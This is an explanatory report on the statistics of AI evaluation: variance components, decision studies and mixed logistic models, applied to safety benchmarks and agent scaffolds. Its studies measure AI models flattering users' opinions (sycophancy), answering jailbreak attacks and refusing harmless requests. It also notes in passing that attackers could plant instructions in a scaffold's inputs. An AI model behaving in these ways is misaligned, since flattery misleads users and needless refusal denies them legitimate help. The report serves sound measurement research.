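Suppose an evaluator has $6,000, and a task costs $20, a scaffold $1,500 and a run of all the models $10. Each of the following plans uses the whole budget.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Cost of scaffolds | Cost of tasks | Cost of runs | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
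| 1 | 150 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $1,500 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 75 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 30 | $4,500 | $600 | $900 | 0.79 |

The best plan uses three scaffolds, which take three quarters of the budget, even though a scaffold costs 75 times as much as a task. A fourth would leave no money for tasks. Most of the gain comes from adding a second scaffold. If a scaffold cost only $500, the evaluator should use five or six, with about 40 or 50 tasks, and would reach 0.87.

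Sanders and colleagues first solve the problem as if fractions of a condition were possible, then search the nearby whole numbers. For the costs in the table, the fractional solution is about 41 tasks and 2.7 scaffolds. *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory* (Sanders, 1991) shows that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard mathematical result, also yields such solutions. It leads to a simple rule when preparation makes up most of the cost and the residual is small: the number of conditions of each kind should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of its variance component to its cost. Because of the square root, a large difference in cost has a fairly modest effect. If tasks and scaffolds had equal variance components, a scaffold that cost 75 times as much as a task would justify only about nine tasks per scaffold.

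The exact optimum rarely matters much. In an example from Sanders and colleagues, an examiner has $3,000 to spend on essay questions and raters. The best plan has eight questions and four raters, costs $2,880 and reaches a coefficient of 0.834. Seven questions and three raters would cost $1,960, about a third less, and reach 0.791. An evaluator should therefore compare several plans near the optimum before paying to raise the coefficient by a few hundredths. For agents, Hardy and colleagues project that running about 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and give a coefficient of about 0.71. Running the full set costs more than $47,000.

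*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that language models have simplified this planning. D studies with human raters had to weigh people's time against the number of questions and occasions. In an automated evaluation, items, prompt wordings and repetitions all use model calls, so an evaluator can trade them against each other within a single computing budget. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) plans this way for systems that search for documents before they answer. It sets a target of 34.35 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and compares three ways of dividing the work. Two of the plans run two searches per question, but one has 446 questions and reads the evidence from each search once, while the other has 174 questions and reads it five times. Scaffolds fit this scheme less well than prompt wordings,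 because someone has to build or adapt them before the first call.

### A precedent from science classrooms

American schools faced a similar planning problem around 1990, when several states began to replace multiple-choice questions with performance assessments, in which students carry out practical tasks. In one task, students used laboratory equipment to find which of three paper towels absorbed the most water. In another, they connected batteries and bulbs to sealed boxes to work out what was inside. Researchers initially worried that raters would disagree about such complex work.

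*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) breaks down the variation in scores from several of these programmes by source. Differences between raters were negligible. The largest source of error was the interaction between person and task, the counterpart of σ²_mt, because students who did well on one task often did poorly on another.

| Assessment | Share of variation from person by task | Eρ² with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
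|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California's state science programme | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |

Tests of military personnel showed the same pattern. The Navy would have needed 17 tasks to rank its machinists, and the Marine Corps 35 to rank its riflemen. One well-trained rater would have been enough in all of these programmes, so the money was better spent on tasks. Adding tasks could solve the problem because the interaction between person and rater was close to zero, which put the ceiling close to 1. An evaluator of AI agents can't count on this unless σ²_ms is small too.

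The number of tasks was still a practical obstacle. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that California would need two and a half hours of testing per student, at 15 minutes a task. The state could test each student less if it only wanted to compare schools. Schools then become the object of measurement, and students become a facet that the tester can sample. To reach a coefficient of 0.80, 25 students per school could each do ten tasks, or 100 students could each do five. Reporting a school's absolute level would take more testing, for example 100 students with 12 tasks each.

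The occasion of measurement can be a larger source of error than the tasks. In *Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures Under Budget Constraints*, Marcoulides and Goldstein describe a brand loyalty questionnaire for which the day of the survey mattered more than the questions. Asking five questions on one occasion gave a coefficient of 0.79. Doubling the number of questions raised it to 0.84, but asking the original five on three occasions raised it to 0.91.

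The science results later turned out to have a similar complication. Most students had done each task only once, so a student who was poorly suited to a task looked the same as one who had a bad day with it. Shavelson and colleagues could separate these effects for 26 students who repeated two tasks several months apart. The lasting interaction between person and task accounted for 32% of the variation, and the part that changed between occasions accounted for 59%. A later reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, confirmed that both interactions contributed to what had looked like an effect of tasks alone.

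The estimated numbers of tasks still hold despite this discovery, since each additional task averages out both kinds of error. The discovery does weaken another remedy, sorting tasks into similar groups and sampling from each. Sorting can't help if the same student does the same task well in May and badly in October. An evaluator who runs each agent once per task could make the same mistake by trying to choose a better mix of tasks when the agents are inconsistent from run to run.

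### Assumptions behind the forecast

A D study predicts the results of a test that nobody has run yet, and assumes the new conditions will resemble those in the pilot. Scaffolds often violate this assumption. Hardy and colleagues note that scaffolds are selected rather than randomly drawn, and that developers often build them together with the benchmarks used to test them.

Suppose a pilot uses three scaffolds adapted from the same original program, and half of the true σ²_ms of 0.5 comes from features that all three share. These features give certain models an advantage that looks like a general difference between models, so the evaluator would estimate σ²_m as 1.25 and σ²_ms as 0.25. For 50 tasks in three scaffolds, the evaluator would then calculate a coefficient of 0.90, but the correct value for scaffolds in general would be 0.72.

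Anand's results for judges also depend on which conditions the universe includes. The single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges that included an outdated model and one Anand had chosen for its weakness. It was 0.798 for the six current models alone. Both figures are correct for their panels, but an evaluator who would never use the weak judge should plan with the higher one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* therefore advises evaluators to run a small pilot over the factors that will vary in deployment, and to treat the resulting recommendations as a diagnosis rather than a mechanical rule.

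The forecast also depends on the pilot having estimated the components well. If the true σ²_ms in the running example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, three scaffolds with 50 tasks would give a coefficient of 0.87, and if it were 1, they would give 0.72. An estimate from a pilot with only two or three scaffolds can easily be wrong by that much. An evaluator who is unsure should calculate the coefficient for a range of plausible values and prefer a plan that keeps it high enough across most of that range.

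Evaluators can test part of the forecast on data they already have. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew small random sets of tasks from their full data and compared each set's ranking of the models with the full ranking. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.93. This supports using fewer tasks, but the small sets and the full data came from the same scaffolds, so the result isn't evidence that the ranking would hold in a new scaffold.

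## How are the components estimated from yes-or-no outcomes and incomplete data?

The table of three models and four attacks was unusually convenient because it covered every combination of model and attack, and every rate was between 10% and 80%. Real test results are individual yes-or-no verdicts. Most verdicts on a strong model are "no", and many combinations of model, attack and scaffold are missing. Analysis of variance works poorly with both problems.

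A single attempt with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but about 0.01 at 1%. The analysis of variance assumes the same residual variance in every cell, so it overstates the noise for strong models and understates it for weak ones. The usual standard error for a single rate also fails near zero. If an attack fails 20 times out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a true success rate as high as 14% is compatible with that result.

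A change in percentage points also means different things at different starting rates. Suppose an attack quadruples the odds of success (successes divided by failures) against two models. It raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 50% to 80% against the weak model and from 2% to 7.5% against the strong one. An analysis of variance would show a large interaction between attack and model, because one rate rose by 30 points and the other by 5.5, even though the attack multiplied both odds by four.

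Real differences can disappear at the floor of a scale as well. In simulations for *Robustness of statistical methods*, the measured difference between two groups shrank towards zero as more responses piled up there. Its confidence interval also narrowed, and equivalence tests began to support the false conclusion that the groups were the same. A safety benchmark that nearly every model passes could mislead an evaluator in the same way. Confidence intervals can also include impossible values, as in an example from *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, where an accuracy of 90% has an interval from 65% to 115%.

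An older remedy is to apply the arcsine transformation to the percentages before analysing them, which gives them an error variance known in advance. *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design* builds a full set of tests on this. But the method requires that proportions not be too extreme when samples are small, so it can't be used for a strong model with 20 attempts per attack.

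### The mixed logistic model

The usual alternative is to model each verdict directly, using log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rate of 50% corresponds to 0, 10% to −2.2, 1% to −4.6 and 0.1% to −6.9, so the scale has no floor. For models, tasks and scaffolds, the mixed logistic model is

log(p_mts / (1 − p_mts)) = μ + ν_m + ν_t + ν_s + ν_mt + ν_ms + ν_ts

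Here p_mts is the probability that model m fails on task t in scaffold s. Each ν is a random effect, which the analyst assumes comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variances of these distributions are the variance components. The equation belongs to the family of generalized linear mixed models, called "mixed" because they combine fixed effects (here the average, μ) with random effects. Item response theory, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies to safety benchmarks, uses closely related equations.

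The equation has no residual because chance enters only when the verdict is drawn, with probability p of a "yes". A decision study (D study) still needs a figure for this variation. To obtain one, statisticians imagine a hidden continuous score behind each verdict, equal to the log-odds plus a random disturbance. The verdict is "yes" when the score is above zero. This gives the right probabilities if the disturbance follows the standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The D study with 150 trials used this value.

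The 3.29 is the same in every dataset because it sets the unit of measurement for the other components. Hardy and colleagues, whose data contain few repeated runs, also tried adding a separate term for the interaction of model, task and scaffold. This term accounted for some of the variation previously treated as noise, but the reliability estimates barely changed.

### The same data on two scales

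On the percentage scale, the residual depends on the average rate, so the components' shares of the total are different. Hardy and colleagues analysed the same verdicts on both scales. One of their nine benchmarks was SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems on which every model scored below 10%.

| Source of variation | SciCode, percentages | SciCode, log-odds | All nine benchmarks, percentages | All nine benchmarks, log-odds |
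|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 23.2% | 71.8% | 23.4% | 29.7% |
| Benchmarks | – | – | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| Models | 1.1% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Scaffolds | 4.1% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Residual | 55.3% | 10.5% | 42.2% | 16.8% |

Interactions make up the rest. On SciCode, the models' share is 5.7% on the log-odds scale and 1.1% on the other scale, even though both figures describe the same results. Neither shares nor generalizability coefficients can therefore be compared across the two scales.

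Rankings and D studies suit the log-odds scale, where effects are additive. A release rule such as "an ASR below 5%" is stated in percentages, so log-odds results must be converted carefully before applying it. If a model's typical request succeeds 1% of the time and the task effects have a standard deviation of 2.4, about what Hardy and colleagues estimated for tasks within a benchmark, the average ASR over all tasks is about 6%, with most of that coming from a minority of easy targets.

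### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

For a single model, an analyst can do a useful calculation without leaving the percentage scale. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. For n_t tasks with n_r runs each, it is

(μ − μ² − σ²_t)/(n_t n_r) + σ²_t/n_t

where μ is the model's average rate and σ²_t is, in this case, the variance between tasks in that one model's rate. The first part is inconsistency within tasks, and the second comes from the choice of tasks. If a model has an average ASR of 5%, with a standard deviation of ten points between tasks, 100 tasks with one run each give a standard error of 2.2 points. Ten runs each reduce it to 1.2 points. Further runs can't bring it below 1.0.

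Whether the second part belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) counts it as error for generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions, but not for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed. In the example, with ten runs per task, the standard error is 0.6 points for the fixed set of tasks and 1.2 points for all similar tasks.

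Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares the resulting confidence intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated runs made the intervals narrower, and a mixed logistic model made them narrower still. Some pairs of frontier models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions, and NIST claims it only when that model is well specified.

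The mixed model also divides the variation into a part between questions and a part within them. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. They answered each penguin question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. On the percentage scale, an average of 83% means the two parts must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so when one is larger, the other is smaller. An evaluator with money for more testing should add questions to the penguin set and run the fallacy questions more times. The three benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so these results don't estimate the variance from attacks or scaffolds.

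### Four scaffolds or five models

Even with a perfect statistical method, four scaffolds provide little information about how much scaffold effects vary. The next table shows the 95% confidence interval for a variance component as a multiple of its estimate, assuming that the effects are normally distributed and measured without error.

| Number of conditions | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
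| 2 | 0.20 | 1,018 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

With four scaffolds, the true variance component could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to fourteen times the estimate. Running more tasks doesn't narrow this range. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had five models, so its wide interval, from 0.000 to 0.879, is unsurprising.

Fields differ on how many conditions are enough for a random effect. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) reports that ecologists ask for at least five and sometimes eight, psychologists for 10 to 20, and sociologists for 30 to 50. It describes the threshold as seemingly arbitrary, and recommends starting with a random effect regardless of the number of conditions and switching to a fixed effect only if the estimated variance is zero. This is sensible for an ecologist who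 is studying how temperature affects plant height and regards differences between mountains as a nuisance. Simulations in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* also showed that average effects can still be estimated well with fewer than five groups, but that the estimated variance between groups can be biased. In a generalizability study (G study), however, that variance is the result, and making scaffolds a fixed facet would narrow the claim to the scaffolds tested.

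Negative estimates are also most common in small studies. If the components from the table of three models and four attacks were the true values and the effects were normally distributed, about one in six repetitions of that study would give a negative estimate for σ²_m. Setting it to zero would imply that the models don't differ at all. A false zero for σ²_ms, the interaction between model and scaffold, is more dangerous for planning. The D study will then miss the limit this interaction places on how much adding tasks can help, and will recommend testing in a single scaffold.

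### Three methods of estimation

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) estimates the components by finding the values that make the observed data most probable, after allowing for the fact that the average is also estimated. On complete, balanced data it agrees with the analysis of variance as long as no estimate is negative. It can also handle missing cells and unequal numbers of runs, and it usually gives zero instead of a negative estimate. REML is designed for models with normally distributed errors. For yes-or-no data, common software uses an approximate version of ordinary maximum likelihood, which also tends to give zero instead of a negative estimate. A reader who sees only the point estimates can't tell whether a zero arose this way or reflects good evidence that a facet doesn't matter.

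The bootstrap measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the components each time. Li (2023), in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*, compared it with three other methods on simulated tests of 100 people and 20 items. The bootstrap performed best overall, but only when Li used a different way of resampling for each component. On yes-or-no data, resampling people gave 80% intervals that contained the true variance between people 77% of the time. For the variance between items, the intervals contained the true value only 39% of the time, compared with 82% when Li resampled people and items together.

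Li's simulated success rate was 50%, so the results are weak evidence about models with success rates near zero. The bootstrap also needs enough conditions to draw from. A random redraw of four scaffolds contains fewer than three different ones on average, and with incomplete data it may drop the only scaffold that two models had in common.

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which values of a component are plausible before the test. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes the remaining uncertainty. The estimates can't be negative, and an analyst can use the whole posterior to calculate the uncertainty in the generalizability coefficient. Hardy and colleagues chose this method because their data were sparse. On the log-odds scale, they estimated nearly the same standard deviation for scaffolds (0.79)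 as for models (0.78). But the scaffold estimate was much less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 1.74 for the 13 scaffolds, compared with 0.52 to 1.07 for the 54 models.

When there are few conditions, the prior strongly affects the estimate. Hardy and colleagues also used several methods to estimate the share of variation in each benchmark that came from scaffolds. The four benchmarks below had two scaffolds each.

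| Benchmark | REML, percentages | Bayesian, percentages | Maximum likelihood, log-odds | Bayesian, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 0% | 38% | 0% | 18% |
| GAIA | 4% | 47% | 3% | 19% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 25% | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| USACO | 7% | 47% | 0% | 9% |

The very large figures in the second column probably come from the prior, which was also used for log-odds and treats a standard deviation of 2.5 as quite plausible. That is reasonable for log-odds, but a score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, and two scaffolds provide too little data to correct the prior. Hardy and colleagues recommend running several methods. The conclusion is robust if the methods agree on which sources are largest, but if they disagree, the benchmark doesn't have enough data to answer the question.

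### HiBayES and small samples

The UK AI Security Institute has developed *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a Bayesian toolkit for yes-or-no outcomes and incomplete data. It groups repeated answers by question, questions by subdomain (such as one coding benchmark), and subdomains by domain (such as coding). Its estimates use partial pooling, which pulls the result for a group with little data towards the average of related groups.

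In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with 47% accuracy and 6,768 reasoning questions with 84% accuracy. Pooling the answers gives 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model weights the two domains equally, so its estimate of overall performance is midway between them. A simple average of the two domain scores would be midway too, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that it wouldn't give a reliable standard error.

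This example doesn't support their further claim that conventional methods produce overconfident intervals. They compare their 95% intervals with intervals of one standard error on either side, which cover only about 68%. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. For reasoning, both run from 83% to 85%. In a second example, which compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, the hierarchical model and conventional t-tests find differences on the same two benchmarks.

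In the third, more informative example, four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistants, about ten times each, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. A standard logistic model fitted this pattern worse than a beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary further between combinations of model, task and effort. Both statistical models included an effect for each task, so the extra variation suggests that particular AI models suited particular tasks. Red-team data may look similar if a jailbreak nearly always or almost never works on a given request.

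Luettgau and colleagues say that their estimates remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per group, but they don't test this on simulated data with known answers. The smallest benchmark in their first two examples has 257 questions, and their GAIA data has 11,650 observations. They also treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which could mislead when samples are small. If one model's ASR interval is 9% to 11% after 2,000 attempts and another's is 2% to 30% after 20 attempts, they would count as equivalent, though the second model could be far safer or far more dangerous.

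An analyst who wants variance components would also have to change some of the priors. In the first example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Coding and reasoning differ by 1.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3. Each domain has enough questions for its score to be estimated well despite this prior, but with only two domains, the prior pulls the estimated standard deviation between them far down. A rough calculation gives about 0.35, which makes the variance component about thirteen times too small.

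### Models and scaffolds must overlap

REML and Bayesian estimation can both handle missing combinations if the remaining data allow the right comparisons. If one company tests model A only in its own scaffold and another tests model B only in a different one, the two models' scores are as hard to compare as scores from attacks tailored to each model. Testing both models in one shared scaffold would allow a fair comparison in that scaffold. Running model A in both scaffolds would show how much the scaffold affects its scores.

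Two models can be compared even if they were never tested in the same scaffold. If A and B were tested in one scaffold, and B and C in another, A and C can be compared through B. This assumes that B's relative standing is about the same in both scaffolds, so the comparison becomes unreliable when σ²_ms is large.

In general, an analyst can separate two components only if some pairs of results share the condition behind one but not the condition behind the other. Hardy and colleagues work out what this requires when the data come from several benchmarks:

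- To separate general differences between models from strengths on particular benchmarks, some models must appear on several benchmarks.
- To do the same for scaffolds, some scaffolds must appear on several benchmarks.
- To separate a general match between model and scaffold from one that exists only on a particular benchmark, the same pairs must recur across benchmarks.

Their own data meet these conditions, but in places only barely. Nine of the 54 models appear on all nine benchmarks and one scaffold appears on eight, but 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 model-scaffold combinations, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The estimated share of the model-by-scaffold interaction on USACO ranges from 0% to 10%, depending on the method.

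A table without gaps can still have the same problem. Stanford AIMS Lab describes results for 134 combinations of model and scaffold on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark. The table is complete if each combination counts as one test-taker, but a model's estimated ability then partly reflects its scaffold.

Software may not warn the analyst when two groups of results have nothing in common, and a Bayesian program with a prior will still return an estimate. Hardy and colleagues used a method without priors, and their estimates stayed stable when they removed AssistantBench, even though this cut the only scaffold link between another benchmark and the rest. An analyst should therefore check the overlap directly by listing which models ran in which scaffolds on which benchmarks. A few extra runs can often fill a gap, for instance by testing every model in one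 common scaffold and a handful of models in every scaffold.

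## How much of a safety score depends on the model, the benchmark and the scaffold?

The data in *Safety Under Scaffolding* have few such gaps. David Gringras tested six models, each in four scaffolds, on the same 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks. He publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the results. The revised version of October 2026 analyses 60,112 scored responses, about 96% of those collected. Most of the missing 4% are sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro, which were excluded because a provider had answered with an older Gemini model.

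The score is the share of responses that count as safe, so higher is better, unlike with an ASR. Each benchmark uses its own definition of "safe".

| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe | Safe responses without a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | Answering questions about people from the passage, not from stereotypes | 90.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over a common misconception | 83.5% |
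| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing 125 harmful requests and answering 375 harmless ones | 74.5% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an answer that doesn't flatter the user's stated opinions | 33.8% |

These rates are not comparable. On the third benchmark, for example, a model that answered every request, including the harmful ones, would score 75%.

The simplest of the four scaffolds is a single direct call to the model. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

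### The average effect of a scaffold

Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe response for every 14 questions. The effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within two points of zero, a margin Gringras had set in advance.

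Gringras also divided the variation in the individual verdicts among its sources.

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The residual includes chance, differences between items within a benchmark, and the three-way interaction, which accounts for about 0.8%. The shares add up to slightly less than 100% because of the missing Gemini results.

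A loss of 7.3 points amounts to only 0.5% of the variation because single yes-or-no verdicts vary so much. When 74% of responses are safe, the variance of a verdict is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19, while the variance of the four scaffold averages is about 0.0009. Even if map-reduce had cut the rate of safe responses to 45%, the scaffold's share of the variation would have been only about 8%.

The comparison between benchmarks and scaffolds (15.1% against 0.5%, or 33 to 1) also doesn't show how reliable a ranking of models is. Both figures are main effects that shift every model's score equally, so they don't change the ranking. The 15.1% mostly reflects that models do well on BBQ and badly on the sycophancy items. For a ranking, the relevant comparison is between the 1.5% for models and the 1.9% for the interaction of model and benchmark. The overall differences between models were smaller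 than the changes in their relative performance from one benchmark to the next.

These shares are not very stable. An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which used all 62,808 responses, attributed 19.3% of the variation to benchmarks, 8.1% to models and 0.4% to scaffolds. In the later version, the models' share is more than four fifths lower, and only the small main effect of scaffolds is nearly unchanged.

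### Effects in opposite directions

A main effect is an average, so large effects of opposite sign can cancel out. The clearest case is map-reduce on the sycophancy items. The figures below show the share of answers that did not flatter the user.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
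| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

On sycophancy, map-reduce moved Opus from first place to third and nearly tripled Llama's score. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it has no effect. These changes are too large to be explained by chance, because with about 500 items per rate, the standard error of a change is roughly three points.

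The same cancellation happens between benchmarks. The next table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless in the pooled results only because gains on other benchmarks offset a loss on BBQ. The loss is an unusual safety failure because it came entirely from items whose passage contains the answer. Accuracy on those items fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, but it rose slightly on items whose passage leaves the answer open. The instructions for the scaffold's critic focus on bias, which may have made the models too ready to say that the answer is unknown.

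Map-reduce has a more mundane problem. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answer the sub-questions almost never see the options. When Gringras put the options back into every call, on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses. Llama 4 recovered nothing. So a good part of the 7.3 points probably comes from a scaffold that garbles the question, and not from models becoming less careful. (Changing the question format alters scores even without a scaffold, as a later section explains.)

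Each sycophancy item opens with a user's self-description, and models sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. This may also have made their answers more sycophantic. Opus copied these details on half of the items and resisted flattery on 19% of those, compared with 46% of the rest. Llama 4 copied them on only a quarter of the items. This analysis was exploratory and compares different items, so the copying may not have caused the difference in Opus's results.

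These details matter for anyone who wants to treat scaffolds as a random facet, because "map-reduce" covers more than one condition. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a version in which every call also sees the original question. With DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items, that version lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28 on the same items.

### The generalizability study

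Gringras then asked how well a model's average over the four benchmarks and four scaffolds would represent its average over all benchmarks and scaffolds of these kinds. The analysis treats benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets. It needs a complete table, so it leaves out Gemini and uses 80 rates, one for each combination of five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The coefficient has the same form as the earlier one for tasks and scaffolds, with benchmarks in place of tasks.

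The resulting coefficient is the 0.251 mentioned earlier, with its very wide interval. The estimate of σ²_m is about 0.00069, so the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The coefficient implies a relative error variance of about 0.0021, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points. Even with more than 9,000 responses per model, the error in a model's average is much larger than the typical difference between models.

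Most of that error comes from the interaction between model and benchmark (σ²_mb), which makes up 58.8% of the random variance. That total evidently excludes differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Dividing σ²_mb by four benchmarks doesn't reduce it much. According to Gringras's decision study, a test with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would still reach only 0.51.

By a rough extrapolation, a dependable ranking, with a coefficient of 0.80, would take about 48 benchmarks. With four benchmarks, the ratio of signal to error is 0.251/0.749, or 0.335. If all the error came from the interaction of model and benchmark, this ratio would grow in proportion to the number of benchmarks. That assumption seems reasonable, because it gives a ratio of 1.0 and a coefficient of 0.50 for twelve benchmarks, and the published coefficient is 0.51. A coefficient of 0.80 requires a ratio of 4, and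 therefore 4 × 4/0.335 ≈ 48 benchmarks. If models also differ in which scaffolds suit them, the evaluator would need still more benchmarks, or more scaffolds.

That figure is at least as uncertain as the coefficient. Gringras repeated the analysis in three other ways, and the last column of this table shows the same extrapolation for each.

| Data | Eρ² | 95% interval | Benchmarks needed for 0.80 |
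|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, four benchmarks | 0.251 | 0.000 to 0.879 | 48 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 | 9 |
| Before exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 | No number is enough |
| Six models, estimated with REML | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 | 28 |

Dropping the sycophancy benchmark leaves only benchmarks on which these models behave more alike, so a higher coefficient is unsurprising. The zero in the third row comes from data that still contained responses from the wrong Gemini model. But reasonable analysts could have made any of these choices, and the number of benchmarks needed ranges from nine to infinity depending on which they made.

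Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. Nobody has shown such a composite to be dependable, which supports that conclusion, but the data don't show that it is undependable either, since 18.4% of the bootstrap samples gave a coefficient above 0.70. The main obstacle to settling this is that there are only five models. When Hardy and colleagues removed one model at a time from their 54, the estimated variance between models stayed stable. The individual interactions, such as the opposite changes in Opus and Llama 4, are much better established than the coefficient because each rests on hundreds of responses.

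### How far the scaffold results reach

The near-zero effect of ReAct is weak evidence about real agents. Gringras's version had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, but no access to files or the web. It called the model a second time only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the recorded cases. In the rest, ReAct was little more than a direct call with longer instructions.

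None of the items was an adversarial attack either, so the study can't estimate any variance component that involves attacks. A scaffold could affect robustness much more when attackers can plant instructions in its inputs. The items also measure bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, which are quite remote from help with weapons or deliberate deception.

The study also has an unusual conflict of interest, because Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. The prompts or the code that extracts answers might suit Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Opus lost more under map-reduce than any other model, so any advantage didn't protect it there. Leaving Opus out reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the interaction between model and scaffold remains clear. Gringras still asks for another team to replicate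 the study with software built using a different model.

### Is safety one trait?

Models would change places between benchmarks if the benchmarks measured different things. Item response theory offers a way to check. Its usual form for safety tests gives each model an ability θ_m and each task a difficulty β_t and a discrimination λ_t:

log(p_mt / (1 − p_mt)) = λ_t(θ_m − β_t)

Here p_mt is the probability that model m responds safely to task t. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely. The task's discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises with ability, so a task with discrimination near zero barely separates models of different ability.

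In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Joshua Fonseca Rivera, Neil Shah and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute fitted this equation to the results of up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, estimating each model's ability separately for each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to look for a small number of underlying dimensions (factors) that could produce the correlations between the benchmarks.

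A single factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language-model judges |
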